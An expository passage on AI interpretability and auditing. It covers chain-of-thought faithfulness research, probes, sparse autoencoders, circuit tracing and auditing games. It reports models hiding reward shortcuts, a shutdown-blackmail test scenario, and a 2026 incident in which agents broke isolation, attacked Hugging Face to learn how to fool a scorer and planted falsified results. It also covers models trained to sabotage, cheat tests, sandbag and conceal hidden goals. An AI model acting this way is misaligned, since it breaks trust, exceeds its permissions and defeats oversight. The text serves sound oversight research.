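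Neither model had been trained to reason at length, as later models were. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025) applied the same idea to two models that had. They asked each question with and without a hint that pointed to one answer. The six kinds of hint included a remark that a Stanford professor favoured the answer, an answer hidden in the question's metadata, and a message that the model had gained unauthorised access to the solution. The researchers kept only the cases in which the model switched to the hinted answer when given the hint. They then measured how often the chain of thought acknowledged using the hint, correcting for answers that would have changed by chance.

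| Hints | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | DeepSeek R1 |
|---|---|---|
| All six kinds | 25% | 39% |
| Hints that involve cheating or unauthorised access | 20% | 29% |

Claude's chains of thought were longer when they left the hint out, averaging 2,064 tokens against 1,439 when they mentioned it, so brevity does not explain the omissions. Both models mentioned hints less often on the harder of the two question sets. Further training that rewarded correct answers initially increased how often Claude mentioned hints, but the rate levelled off at 28% on the easier set and 20% on the harder one.

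In a separate experiment, Chen and colleagues trained models in six environments where using a planted shortcut earned a reward for a wrong answer. The models learned to use it on more than 99% of the prompts. In five of the six environments, the shortcut appeared in their written reasoning less than 2% of the time.

The result shows that a model's silence about a factor is poor evidence that the factor had no effect. It does not show that three quarters of what Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote was false, because the experiment measures how often a model leaves out one particular influence. That influence was very easy to use, since the model only had to copy a letter. The questions were multiple-choice, and the models date from early 2025.

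An auditor can partly make up for this by reading more cases. Suppose a note in the file, "valued customer since 2009", sways the login model, and the chain of thought mentions the note in a quarter of the decisions it sways. One chain of thought will probably not reveal the note's influence, but the chance that all ten chains of thought from ten such decisions omit it is 0.75^10, or about 6%. At a disclosure rate of 2%, the auditor would need to read about 150 such decisions for similar odds. This calculation assumes that the omissions are independent. If training has led the model never to mention such notes, reading more cases will not reveal their influence.

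### Reasoning that the answer depends on

A model's written reasoning sometimes produces its answer and sometimes only justifies an answer reached another way. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) describes an example of the second kind. The researchers gave Claude 3.5 Haiku a calculation that involved multiplying the cosine of a large number by 5, and added that the user had worked it out by hand and got 4. The model cannot compute such a cosine itself, but it wrote down a value, multiplied it by 5 and got 4. Measurements inside the model showed that it had worked backwards from the user's 4 to find a cosine that would fit, although its written reasoning presented the 4 as the result of the cosine.

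A justification of this kind can disappear without affecting the answer, but some reasoning has to be written down. A model has a fixed number of layers, so a single pass can perform only a limited number of steps that depend on one another. In a longer calculation, the model has to write down intermediate results for later passes to read. Without them it gets the answer wrong, so training that rewards right answers will tend to preserve them. The note about a valued customer can sway the login model in one pass, but comparing forty login times in three time zones with the dates of a trip probably takes written work, which an auditor can follow.

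One way to test whether a model relies on its chain of thought is to alter it. In *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023) cut the reasoning short or inserted a mistake, then checked whether the answer changed. It often changed on some tasks but hardly ever on others, which suggests that on the latter the models mostly didn't rely on the written reasoning. In *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite "Unfaithfulness"* (2025), METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, repeated the hint experiments with hints that required substantial reasoning to use. The models then almost always wrote out that reasoning.

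*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (July 2026) provides more direct evidence. Gurnee and colleagues suppressed the internal representations that Claude Sonnet 4.5 uses for silent reasoning, using a method described below. On a set of school mathematics problems, this reduced the model's performance much less when it wrote out its steps than when it answered straight away. Writing out the steps apparently replaced some of the reasoning that the model would otherwise have done internally.

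However, the amount of reasoning a model can do without writing it down can change. Gurnee and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.5 the sum (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, which it solved without writing any steps. Inside the model, 21 appeared first, then 42, then 49. An auditor reading the output would see only 49. As models become able to do longer calculations this way, they will need to write out fewer kinds of reasoning. In September 2026, OpenAI said its newest model, GPT-6 Astra, showed "a substantial decrease in chain-of-thought monitorability" compared with previous models, according to Gizmodo.

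Reasoning that a model must write out to complete a task can also describe its method fully but omit its purpose. A login agent might need to write out its comparison of forty login times, but not to state that it was looking for an excuse to let a valued customer in. Agents that work for days and coordinate with others have more reason to write down their purposes, and a security incident in 2026 gave outsiders a chance to read them.

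### Reconstructing the motives behind the Hugging Face attack

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. In the test, ExploitGym, each agent had to attack a target program through one specified weakness and retrieve a piece of data called a flag. ExploitGym's developers estimate that 30 to 40% of the targets are impossible to exploit that way. About 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face.

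*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) draws on about 1,300 transcripts, each with one agent's actions and its unedited chain of thought, and more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had sent one another. Two of the investigators work for METR and the third for Redwood Research, and they spent six days at OpenAI. They reached a different conclusion from the one that someone who saw only the agents' actions would probably reach, which is that the agents were stealing test answers, since they downloaded private datasets related to such tests.

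Within hours of finding one another, the agents had worked out how to calculate the flags without attacking the targets. But they had concluded from a paper about ExploitGym that an automated scorer would read their transcripts and reject any flag they had obtained in the wrong way. So they wanted to learn how the scorer worked in order to fool it, and hoped that Hugging Face's private data would contain clues.

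OpenAI had not set up such a check, so the agents could have passed by submitting the calculated flags. Their mistaken belief about the scorer therefore led to much of the attack. An investigator could tell from server logs which files the agents took, but probably could not have inferred that belief from them.

Wijk and colleagues counted the motives by having AI agents label the reasoning of 100 attackers that joined during the busiest hour. Most attackers received several labels.

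| Motive found in the agent's reasoning | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Source code of the scorer, information about it or access to it | 97 |
| Solutions, or records of other attempts, in private datasets | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
| Opportunistic exploration | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
| A way to reset the target program | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

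When the labelling agent had to pick one main motive for each attacker, it chose the scorer for about 60% and solutions or other agents' records for about 30%. Wijk and colleagues think these motives were often hard to separate, since records of other attempts might also reveal how the scorer worked.

The reasoning also showed that many agents knew the attack was outside their task. One acknowledged this, then wrote, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." A search of all the transcripts found between three and six agents that considered alerting a human, but none of them did. Separate searches for deception and attempts to evade detection found frequent reasoning about getting past automated security checks, but only rare and weak signs of wanting to hide from people.

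### How far to trust the reconstruction

Wijk and colleagues call their answers preliminary. Many transcripts ran to millions of tokens, so instances of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol did most of the reading, using roughly $400,000 in free credits from the company. The researchers did not have time to check the motive labels in detail, but they did find that one analysis agent had overlooked a large amount of data in an early figure and another had invented differences between two datasets.

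The analysis agents also tended to adopt the viewpoint of the agents they were reading about. For example, they did not clearly say that an attacker had been deceptive in submitting a malicious change to Hugging Face's code under a harmless-sounding description. GPT-5.6 Sol had itself accounted for about 5% of the attackers. Wijk and colleagues noticed no lies in its analysis but could not rule them out.

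The records were also incomplete, covering a bit over 90% of the agents' activity on the message board. About 7% of the transcripts contained falsified results, which agents had planted while testing ways to fool the scorer. The researchers found only small, obvious falsifications, but they may have missed subtler ones. The agents seemed to have no interest in altering their chains of thought, apparently because they did not expect the scorer to read them. Their reasoning may therefore have been more trustworthy than the record of what they did.

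A more basic limit is that the investigators could not test motives by experiment, because about 95% of the attackers were instances of an internal research model that OpenAI had deactivated after the incident. They could not restart the model, tell it that no scorer would read its transcript, and see whether it still attacked Hugging Face. The table therefore counts the motives that agents expressed, some of which may have been justifications rather than actual motives.

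Some evidence still supports the main finding. Agents with different tasks gave the same motive in private reasoning and in messages to one another, and they organised much of their work around it. One coordinating agent sent others to look for a connection between Hugging Face's servers and the ExploitGym targets. When they found none, it seemed to abandon the attack, although its transcript ends soon afterwards and it may have run out of budget.

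### Probes, sparse autoencoders and circuit tracing

Researchers can examine a model's activations without relying on what it writes. At each token, every layer of the network produces a vector of activations, which is a list of thousands of numbers. Methods for reading these vectors differ in how much the reader has to know beforehand.

A probe answers one question that somebody has chosen in advance. To find out whether the login model regards a case as fraud, an engineer collects its activations on a few hundred cases, labels each as fraudulent or honest, and fits a linear classifier:

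score = w · h + b

Here *h* is the activation vector, and training sets the weights *w* and the constant *b*. The output is one number for each new case. A high score means that the activations contain information about fraud, but not that the model used it in its decision.

A sparse autoencoder needs no question in advance. It is a small network that rewrites each activation vector as a combination of features from a very long list, with only a few of them active at a time. Training minimises

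‖h − ĥ‖² + λ Σ fᵢ

where ĥ is the reconstruction of *h*, fᵢ is the strength of feature *i*, and λ is the price of keeping features active, much like the price CORELS puts on each extra rule. The output is a list of active features and their strengths. To name a feature, a person or another model looks at the texts that activate it most, so the name is an interpretation. Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, extracted up to 34 million features from Claude 3 Sonnet, including one that responded to the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages and in pictures.

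Circuit tracing connects such features. For one prompt, a program calculates how strongly each active feature contributes to features in later layers and to the model's output, discards the weak connections, and draws the rest as arrows in a diagram. When Lindsey and colleagues asked a model for the capital of the state that contains Dallas, the arrows led from Dallas to Texas, and from Texas and "capital" to Austin. To check a diagram, researchers change a feature and see whether the model's output changes as the diagram implies.

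Circuit tracing also exposed a false explanation that involved no deception. Asked for 36 + 59, Claude 3.5 Haiku used one path to estimate the size of the sum and another to work out its last digit, then combined the results to get 95. Asked how it had done this, it described the school method of adding 6 and 9 and carrying the 1. Lindsey and colleagues report that circuit tracing gave them satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

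### Negative results for sparse autoencoders

Several groups have found that features with readable names add little when there is a definite task, even though they look like good explanations. In *Negative Results for Sparse Autoencoders on Downstream Tasks*, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2025) at Google DeepMind tried to detect harmful intent in users' requests. An ordinary probe on the activations was almost perfect, even on kinds of request absent from its training data. Classifiers that used a few autoencoder features did clearly worse on those requests. Training the autoencoder on chat data closed only about half the gap, and the team gave this line of research a lower priority.

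*Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) compares sparse autoencoders with simpler methods on a broader set of 113 datasets. The tests included difficult conditions, such as very few examples or wrong labels, in which a list of meaningful features ought to help. The autoencoders did better on some datasets but had no consistent advantage.

*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) suggests a reason. On artificial data with known features, the autoencoders reproduced 71% of the variation but recovered only 9% of the features. On real language models, the researchers compared normal autoencoders with versions they had partly fixed at random values. The partly random versions scored 0.87 for interpretability, against 0.90 for the normal ones. As with the bird outline from an untrained network, an explanation can look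 sensible even if the method has learned very little about the model.

A probe is simpler than an autoencoder and usually at least as good when the question is known in advance. An autoencoder may still lead researchers to questions they had not thought of, but each one needs a separate test.

### Reading the words a model is ready to say

Gurnee and colleagues use a different dictionary, the model's own vocabulary. Their method, the Jacobian lens, works as follows:

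1. Take an activation vector in some middle layer, and compute how a small change in it would alter the last layer at this token and all later ones. The table of these effects is called a Jacobian.
2. Average the Jacobians over many positions in 1,000 varied texts. What remains is the vector's general tendency to make the model say certain things, whatever the current text.
3. Multiply a new activation by this average, and convert the result into word scores with the model's own final step.

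The readout for a vector *h* in layer ℓ is softmax(W · norm(J_ℓ h)), where J_ℓ is the averaged Jacobian and *W* is the table the model uses to turn its last layer into word scores. The output is a ranked list of words. Given "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", Claude Sonnet 4.5 answers 8. "Spider" ranks high in its middle layers, although the word appears in neither the prompt nor the answer.

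The researchers then tested whether the model used "spider" to reach its answer. They swapped the part of the activation that stood for "spider" with the part for "ant", leaving the rest unchanged, and the answer changed to 6. On 50 questions with one unspoken step, such swaps produced the expected new answer in 54% of trials with Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70% with Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5. They were less reliable in another test, where the same swap (France for China, for example) had to correctly change the answers to several different questions. That worked in 76 of 192 trials, or 101 with a swap of double strength.

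These words occupy a small part of the activations but strongly affect silent reasoning. Gurnee and colleagues built separate probes for the unspoken steps and split each probe into a part that the lens could express and a remainder. The expressible part typically explained 10 to 15% of the probe's variance, yet swapping it changed the answer in 61% of trials. Swapping the remainder changed the answer in 28% of trials, and in only 6% when the researchers held the expressible part fixed.

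Even so, a word can appear in the readout without being used for the task. When Sonnet 4.5 read a Spanish passage, "Spanish" appeared in the readout whatever the researchers asked it to do. After they swapped "Spanish" for "French", the model identified the language as French and named Victor Hugo as a famous author in that language. But when asked to continue the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish. A word in the readout is therefore only a possible reason for the model's output, and an engineer needs to swap it to test whether the model used it.

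### When the readout and the text disagree

Gurnee and colleagues first established which side Sonnet 4.5 preferred on questions without an obvious right answer, such as animal welfare versus cheap food. They then wrote the opening words of its reply so that it chose the other side. In 88% of cases, the model went on to argue for that side. Right after the forced choice, the word "BUT" appeared much more strongly in its activations than when the researchers had filled in the side it preferred. Someone reading only the reply would have seen a reasoned case with no sign of this conflict.

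In another experiment, the model played an office assistant that learned it would be shut down and could blackmail the executive responsible. Its output said the situation looked like a test in 71% of runs, and it attempted no blackmail in 180 runs. When the researchers removed the activations for words such as "fake", "fictional" and "scenario", the model mentioned a test in only 3% of runs and attempted blackmail in 13 of 180, or about 7%. Treating the situation as a test was therefore one cause of the model's good behaviour, but not the only one, since it still refused in most runs, often on the grounds that blackmail was wrong.

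Single words are weak evidence for an explanation, though. In the blackmail case, "fake" seems to have expressed suspicion about the scenario. When Opus 4.5 read search results that somebody had fabricated, the word reflected a correct judgement about them. When Opus 4.6 failed to find a bug in a program and decided to invent one, it referred to the model's own dishonesty. The researchers could tell these meanings apart only because they also had the text.

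The lens can read only concepts that fit into one token, and its output is mostly noise in roughly the first third of the layers. The words it returns never account for more than a tenth of the variation in the activations. Gurnee and colleagues add that a well-practised bad habit might bypass this part of the model, as the continuation in Spanish did. The absence of suspicious words from a readout is therefore no better evidence that a model is not misbehaving than their absence from a chain of thought.

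These internal methods also require access to the model's activations. Anyone can try them on an open model, and Hugging Face's *J-Space* reproduces a small example of the lens that way. A company that rents a closed model over the internet usually can't see the activations, and often receives only a summary of the chain of thought. To find out whether the note "valued customer since 2009" affects the model's login decisions, the company would have to run a few hundred case files with and without the note, several times each, and compare the verdicts.

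## How do explanation and auditing depend on each other?

An auditor examines a system she did not build against stated criteria, and explanations can give her evidence about it. For instance, if the explanation of a blocked login gives some weight to the browser name, she knows what to test next. But a program computed that explanation, and someone at the company chose the program and its settings, so somebody has to audit the explanation by checking it against the model before anyone relies on it.

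An auditor who had only the company's explanations would have to trust them in order to audit them. The other evidence she can use depends on how much the company lets her see.

### What each kind of access tells an auditor

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes four main kinds of access to an AI system. With black-box access, an auditor chooses inputs and sees the outputs. Grey-box access adds some internal information, such as the probabilities behind an output. White-box access covers the weights, activations and gradients, and lets the auditor train the model further. Outside-the-box access covers information about how the company built and uses the system, including its code, documentation, training data and internal test results.

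The neural network from the earlier example has learned to let in any login with the monitoring program's rare browser name. The company doesn't know this and claims that no browser name will make the network let in a login it would otherwise block.

| What the auditor has | What she can do | What she may learn |
|---|---|---|
| Outputs | Resubmit blocked logins under other browser names | The claim is false, if she happens to try the rare name |
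| The company's explanations | Look for decisions in which the browser name contributed | A reason to test browser names, or false reassurance |
| Logs | Look for browser names that the service never blocks | The rare name, if the company also logs the logins it accepts |
| Weights | Use gradients to search for a name that lowers the score | The rare name, or proof that the name has no effect |
| Training data and labels | Sort the honest logins by browser name | Where the fault came from and how to remove it |

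An auditor can use queries to refute the company's claim but not to prove it, because there are too many browser names to try. By inspecting the model's weights, the auditor can sometimes do both. If every weight that multiplies the browser name were zero, the name could not affect the score, and the auditor would have proved the claim without any queries.

Large models are rarely so simple, but internal access can still provide evidence that something is absent. Casper and colleagues give the example of an auditor who worries that a language model panders to its users' politics. If she sees only outputs, she can collect conversations in which the model does not pander, but she cannot rule out that it does so in others. If she has the activations, she can train a classifier on them to detect whether the user has come across as conservative or liberal. If no such classifier works, the model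 probably does not carry the information it would need to pander. This is not proof, because she cannot try every possible classifier.

Black-box audits have other weaknesses. An auditor who sees only outputs cannot tell whether a good result comes from the model or from a filter in front of it, and a company that knows the test cases can adjust the model's answers to those cases without fixing the flaw. Attackers may also have better tools than the auditor. Casper and colleagues point out that attackers developed several of the most effective attacks on closed language models using open models, where they had access to gradients, and the attacks then worked on the closed models too.

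*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) treats black-box access as the minimum for an informative audit and lists its advantages: it works for any type of model, carries fewer risks than deeper access, and shows how the system would behave in practice. This is compatible with the view that auditors need deeper access, since a minimum may not be enough. Black-box access shows how the system would behave in practice only if the company gives the auditor the same system its customers use and the system behaves the same way under test. The second condition is doubtful for language models, since Claude Sonnet 4.5 attempted blackmail only after researchers had suppressed its suspicion that the situation was fictional.

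Companies worry that auditors with deeper access will leak their models. Casper and colleagues describe three protections. The company can run the auditor's programs on its own servers, so that the weights never leave them. It can invite the auditor to a secure room on its premises, much as the International Atomic Energy Agency sends inspectors to nuclear plants. Or it can bind the auditor by contract and by conflict-of-interest rules, as in financial auditing. The voluntary outside audits that Casper and colleagues knew of in January 2024 had relied on black-box access and limited documentation. By contrast, the investigators of the 2026 attack on Hugging Face read unedited chains of thought at OpenAI but could not query the model behind most of the attack.

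*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022) proves that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, some backdoors cannot be detected by inspection, even with full access.

### How many queries an honest explanation saves

If an auditor has to rely on queries, explanations might reduce the number she needs. *XAudit* (Yadav, Moshkovitz and Chaudhuri, 2022) works out by how much. In its setting, a company keeps its model secret but tells the auditor the model's type, such as a decision tree. She submits inputs one at a time, and for each she receives the decision and an explanation of a kind both sides agreed on beforehand. She stops when she can answer the audit question yes or no.

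The auditor wants to know whether the model is sensitive to a particular feature, meaning that at least two inputs that differ only in that feature get different decisions. Without explanations, she can submit random pairs of inputs that differ only in that feature. If 1% of all such pairs get different decisions, she needs about 300 pairs, or 600 queries, for a 95% chance of finding at least one.

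For a linear model, a counterfactual explanation reduces this to one query. Suppose a model blocks a login if

3p + 4d > 10

where *p* is the number of wrong passwords and *d* is the distance from the owner's home in thousands of kilometres. The model also receives the hour, but gives it a weight of zero. A login with two wrong passwords from 3,500 kilometres away comes to 20, so the service blocks it. The counterfactual is the nearest input on the other side of the threshold, and the shortest way there runs in the direction of the weights. It lies just beyond 0.8 wrong passwords and 1,900 kilometres, with the hour unchanged. (Nobody can enter 0.8 of a wrong password, but the method treats every feature as continuous.) The auditor can see from this one answer that the model ignores the hour and uses the other two features. She even learns the ratio of their weights, since *p* fell by 1.2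 and *d* by 1.6, which is 3 to 4.

This method depends on how "nearest" is defined. Yadav and colleagues use straight-line distance, so the nearest counterfactual changes every feature with a nonzero weight. Customers usually get a counterfactual that changes as few features as possible, which in this example might be only the distance feature. An auditor could not conclude from that counterfactual that wrong passwords have no effect.

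For a decision tree, the natural explanation is the path that the input took. If the feature being audited appears on the path, the auditor stops. Otherwise, she picks a question on the path, changes the input so that it takes the other branch, and reads the new path. Yadav and colleagues ran this procedure 1,000 times per tree on three public datasets. For trees up to fifteen levels deep, the averages were as follows.

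| Dataset | Nodes in the tree | Queries with paths | Random queries without explanations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 1,158 | 10 | 160 |
| Forest cover | 4,196 | 2 | 9 |
| Credit default | 1,030 | 54 | 905 |

These savings are large, but the stopping rule is slightly too lenient, because a tree can test a feature and reach the same decision on both branches. An auditor who finds the feature on a path should still look for a pair of inputs that confirms the feature affects the decision.

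Anchors, a third kind of explanation, give a region around the input in which the decision stays the same, so the auditor doesn't need to query the points inside it. In the worst case this saves no queries, because a region can be accurate and still extend only away from the threshold. But with typical anchors on the income data, the auditor used fewer than half as many queries as she did without anchors and estimated the weights more accurately.

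*XAudit* does not test feature attributions, which are unlikely to help an auditor as much as counterfactuals do. The impossibility theorem of Bilodeau and colleagues implies that a model can be very sensitive to a feature whose attribution is zero, so a zero in the company's explanation would not settle the auditor's question. A counterfactual also has the advantage that she can check part of it with one more query, by submitting the changed input and seeing whether the decision changes.

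### What happens when the answers may be false

All these savings depend on the company answering honestly. If it answers from a different model, the auditor cannot detect this, so Yadav and colleagues suggest that the company give its model to a trusted third party. A company might also report its decisions truthfully but give false explanations, perhaps because the auditor already knows some of the decisions and would notice a false one.

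The auditor can check the explanations, but this may take more work than the explanations save. An anchor comes with a claimed precision, which is the share of inputs in its region that get the same decision. Checking this share to within one percentage point with 95% confidence takes about 18,400 samples under the bound that Yadav and colleagues use, whereas the auditor could have answered her original question with 300 random pairs. Yadav and colleagues therefore advise her not to use anchors if the company is likely to lie. For counterfactuals, it is easy to check that the decision changes but hard to check that no closer input would have changed it.

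In *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts*, Bordt, Finck and colleagues (2022) explain why a company might have a reason to give misleading explanations. When developers debug their own model, they all want the most informative explanation. But when a bank refuses a loan and the applicant suspects discrimination, the bank has to supply an explanation that the applicant may use against it. The login company is in the same position if a thief has emptied a customer's account. The customer wants to know whether the model ignored an obvious warning, while the company would rather show that the login looked ordinary.

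The company can choose among many defensible explanations, so it does not have to lie. It can choose the method, and Bordt and colleagues found that four methods gave markedly different attributions for the same person and model. If it uses counterfactuals, it can choose which one to present. On a credit dataset with 20 features, every applicant had more than 100 counterfactuals. It can also choose the reference. In the login example, changing the reference alone reduced the country's Shapley value from 0.25 to 0.

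A company with two equally accurate models can even choose the one with the more convenient explanations, and nobody could object on grounds of accuracy. On a diabetes dataset, a linear regression and a random forest agreed on 94% of their predictions, but their SHAP explanations could differ where the predictions agreed.

Bordt and colleagues also trained a classifier on breast cancer data, where it reached 96% accuracy, and then trained the same kind of classifier on random labels. The two models' SHAP explanations were hard to tell apart, so someone who read only the explanations might not have noticed that one model had learned nothing useful.

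A company could choose a convenient explanation, or it could present a false one. Researchers have repeatedly shown that explanations can be made to misrepresent a model, and the survey *Adversarial attacks and defenses in explainable artificial intelligence* (2023) describes this work.

Bordt and colleagues conclude that an auditor who can query the system should ignore the company's explanations and test the decisions directly. If she suspects discrimination, for example, she can submit her own set of applicants and compare the results. They call the explanations useless once she has this access, which seems too strong, since explanations reduced the number of queries from 905 to 54 in *XAudit*. A company's explanation can give her leads, because if it points her to a test that the model fails, the failure is real no matter who supplied the explanation or why. But it is weak evidence that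 nothing is wrong, because she would be relying on the company's word.

### Can customers check explanations together?

Customers might try to do without an auditor by pooling the decisions and explanations they have received. *Auditing Local Explanations is Hard* (Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg, 2024) calculates how much data this would take. The paper treats a local explanation as a simple rule together with the region in which it is supposed to hold. For example, the explanation "We block logins from new devices in unusual countries" is inaccurate if some other customers' logins fit that description and got through.

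The test needs several logins from the same region, so smaller regions require more data. If a random login falls in the region with probability λ, the number of logins required is roughly proportional to 1/λ. When λ is 1%, a few thousand logins may be enough for a rough check. An explanation that applies to only one login in ten million would take tens of millions of logins to check, far more than most groups of customers generate.

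The regions can shrink very fast as the number of features grows. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg constructed an example in which the data lie on three spheres, one inside the other, and the middle sphere belongs to a different class from the other two. Any linear explanation for a point on the outer sphere is then either wrong for at least a sixth of its region or limited to a region with a probability of at most

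3^(1 − d)

where *d* is the number of features. With 20 features, that is less than one in a billion. A service with 86 million logins a day would see a comparable login about once every two weeks.

They designed this example to make the point, and auditing may be easier with real data. They accept that people can audit anchors for tables with few columns, so customers could probably check explanations of the three-input login model. They are much more pessimistic about images. Their analysis also leaves out Shapley values, which do not come with a region or a rule, so it is unclear what the customers would compare.

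Passing the test would not make an explanation trustworthy either. The rule may match the model's decisions and still mislead, for instance by mentioning new devices when the model responds to the wrong passwords that usually accompany them. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg see no solution except a third party with more access to the model, and perhaps to the training data.

### Explanations that the auditor computes herself

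An auditor with such access can compute the explanations herself, which takes most of the choices away from the company. Before she sees any results, she fixes the method, settings and reference, and preferably publishes them, so that nobody can accuse her of picking a convenient explanation. She may need data from the company for a suitable reference, and the weights if she wants to use integrated gradients. She can also plant a flaw in a copy of the model and check whether her method finds it, which she could not do with only the company's finished explanations.

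This still lets the company choose the model, and it does not establish that the model the auditor examines is the one that made the decision. The company could show her a well-behaved version and use another for its customers, or replace the model after she leaves.

Yadav, Laufer and colleagues (2025), in *ExpProof*, offer a cryptographic answer to the problem of swapped models. It works for a company that wants to keep its weights secret, and roughly follows these steps:

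1. Before it answers any queries, the company publishes a commitment to the weights. This works like a sealed envelope. Nobody can read the weights from it, but the company cannot later pretend that it contained different ones.
2. The customer sends an input and a random number. The program combines that number with one that the company committed to earlier, and uses the result to generate the variants for LIME, so neither side can choose convenient variants.
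3. The company returns the decision, the LIME explanation and a zero-knowledge proof. This is a short file that shows that the company did the calculation correctly with the committed weights, without revealing them.
4. The customer's computer checks the proof.

To save time, the proof shows only that the company's solution is close enough to the best-fitting linear model, which is easier to verify than LIME's search for that model.

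The researchers tested this on three datasets with 14 to 23 features, using 300 variants per explanation. Producing a proof for a neural network took up to 1.5 minutes on a server with 64 processors, checking it took up to 0.12 seconds, and the proof file was at most 13 kilobytes. Converting the weights to a format the proofs could use reduced accuracy by about 1%. The models were tiny, either neural networks with two layers of 16 units or forests of five or six trees.

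They also tried a version of LIME that finds the nearest input with the opposite decision and explains that input. This addresses the empty explanations that Warnecke and colleagues found for harmless apps. This version took 4.85 minutes per proof instead of 1.17.

A login service could not do this for every decision, because 86 million logins a day at 1.17 minutes each would require about 70,000 such servers running around the clock. It could do this for disputed decisions if it had committed to the model before the dispute arose. The customer would do almost none of the computation.

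A valid proof shows that the company ran LIME correctly on the committed model, but not that LIME's explanation is faithful. Yadav and colleagues acknowledge that a company could train a model to make biased decisions that correctly computed explanations would not reveal. Ruling that out would require a further proof of how the company trained the model, and others have studied such proofs. *ExpProof* also assumes that the customer supplies the input. For logins, the company records the device and country itself, so the customer would need evidence that those records were right.

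### Blind tests of auditors

Researchers can test whether access and explanations help in practice by hiding a fault and having auditors look for it. In Anthropic's *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025), one group of researchers secretly trained a language model to pursue the goal of getting high scores from reward models, which are programs that developers often use to score a language model's answers during training. Reward models have systematic errors. The researchers taught the language model about a number of these errors, then trained it to exploit some of them. It also exploited others that the training had never rewarded, apparently because it had learned the general goal. The researchers also trained it not to reveal this goal.

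Four teams then investigated the model without knowing what was wrong with it. They could test its behaviour, use interpretability tools and analyse its training data, though their access varied. Three teams found the hidden goal. According to *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), the successful teams relied heavily on samples of the training data, and the team that failed had no access to the data.

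This supports the case for outside-the-box access, although one failure among four teams is weak evidence. The same teams cannot repeat the game, because they now know the answer. Others can study a similar model, because Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025) released a copy of the model and its datasets in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*.

Anthropic has since set up another blind game with three models that it trained to sabotage Anthropic's work, for example by deleting data or making harmful changes to code. The models generally do this only when Anthropic's staff use them internally, so an auditor who queried them like an ordinary customer would mostly see normal behaviour. Anthropic did not train them to hide the sabotage or evade audits, so they are easier to catch than a model that does both.

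To get more than a handful of results, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026), in *AuditBench*, replaced the human auditors with an AI agent. They trained copies of Llama 3.3 70B, an open language model, to each have one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users, favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions or inventing citations. They instilled each behaviour in two ways, with invented documents that described it or with sample conversations that demonstrated it. They then used two kinds of training, one more effective than the other, to stop the models from disclosing the behaviour, which produced 56 models in total.

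The auditing agent ran on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model. It could always chat with the target, and in most tests it had one other tool. After a fixed amount of work, it made ten guesses about the target's hidden behaviour, and it succeeded if a separate language model judged any of them correct. The researchers ran it 16 times on each target with each of 13 sets of tools.

| What the agent had besides ordinary chat | Success rate |
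|---|---|
| Nothing | 35.5% |
| Continuing raw text, with many generated prompts | 58.0% |
| Making the model write the user's messages, with many generated prompts | 53.2% |
| Writing the start of the model's answers, with many generated prompts | 51.6% |
| Results from Petri, an automated tester, with its standard settings | 30.9% |
| Altering the model's activations to make it more honest | 22.3% |

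The three best tools count as black-box because they do not reveal the model's internals, but an auditor with only a chat window could not use them. They also needed a second AI model to generate the prompts. When the agent had to generate the prompts itself, the same three techniques achieved only 34.5 to 35.0%, no better than chat alone. The agent never tried raw text continuation in two thirds of the runs that offered it.

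Internal tools helped less, and how much they helped depended on how the target was trained. For models trained on documents and only mildly against confessing, the five internal tools raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. For models trained more strongly against confessing, the tools lowered it by three to four percentage points. The hardest targets were trained on sample conversations and more strongly against confessing. The agent succeeded in an average of 22.2% of runs on these targets, and no tool improved on ordinary chat by more than 2.1 points.

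Some internal evidence did help. One model was sceptical of AI regulation whenever a user brought up specific legislation. With chat alone, the agent found this in one of 16 runs. With a sparse autoencoder, it succeeded in 8, after features related to regulation and criticism of government led it to ask about AI policy. With an activation oracle, a model that describes another model's activations in words, it succeeded in 14. Two of the best black-box tools did slightly better, at 15.

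In other cases, the agent had the right evidence but failed to use it properly. One model cheated on impossible programming problems by writing code that returned the expected test results. The autoencoder reported features related to the format of programming problems, but the agent kept asking general questions about puzzles and code. Another model became more enthusiastic as a conversation went on. Petri's summaries described this directly, but the agent mistook it for flattery.

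False evidence did the most damage. The tool meant to make models more honest often led them to report faults they did not have, and the agent spent its time investigating these reports. It treated them as explanations of the model's behaviour without checking whether the tool produced accurate reports, so its success rate fell well below what it achieved with no tool.

In *AuditBench*, the internal tools were less useful than the best black-box ones. This does not contradict Casper and colleagues or count against granting full access, since an auditor with full access can also use every black-box tool. The results show that full access is of limited use until someone builds good tools for it. None of the 13 sets of tools included the training data, so the experiment does not test the main lesson of the earlier game with human teams.

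The absolute success rates are probably a poor guide to real audits. A stronger agent might use the tools better, and Sheshadri and colleagues note that this kind of narrow training may leave traces that make a behaviour easier to find than one that developed by accident. They also report another game, by Taylor and others, in which auditors with black-box access could not identify models that deliberately underperformed on capability tests.

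### Do laws that require audits also require explanations?

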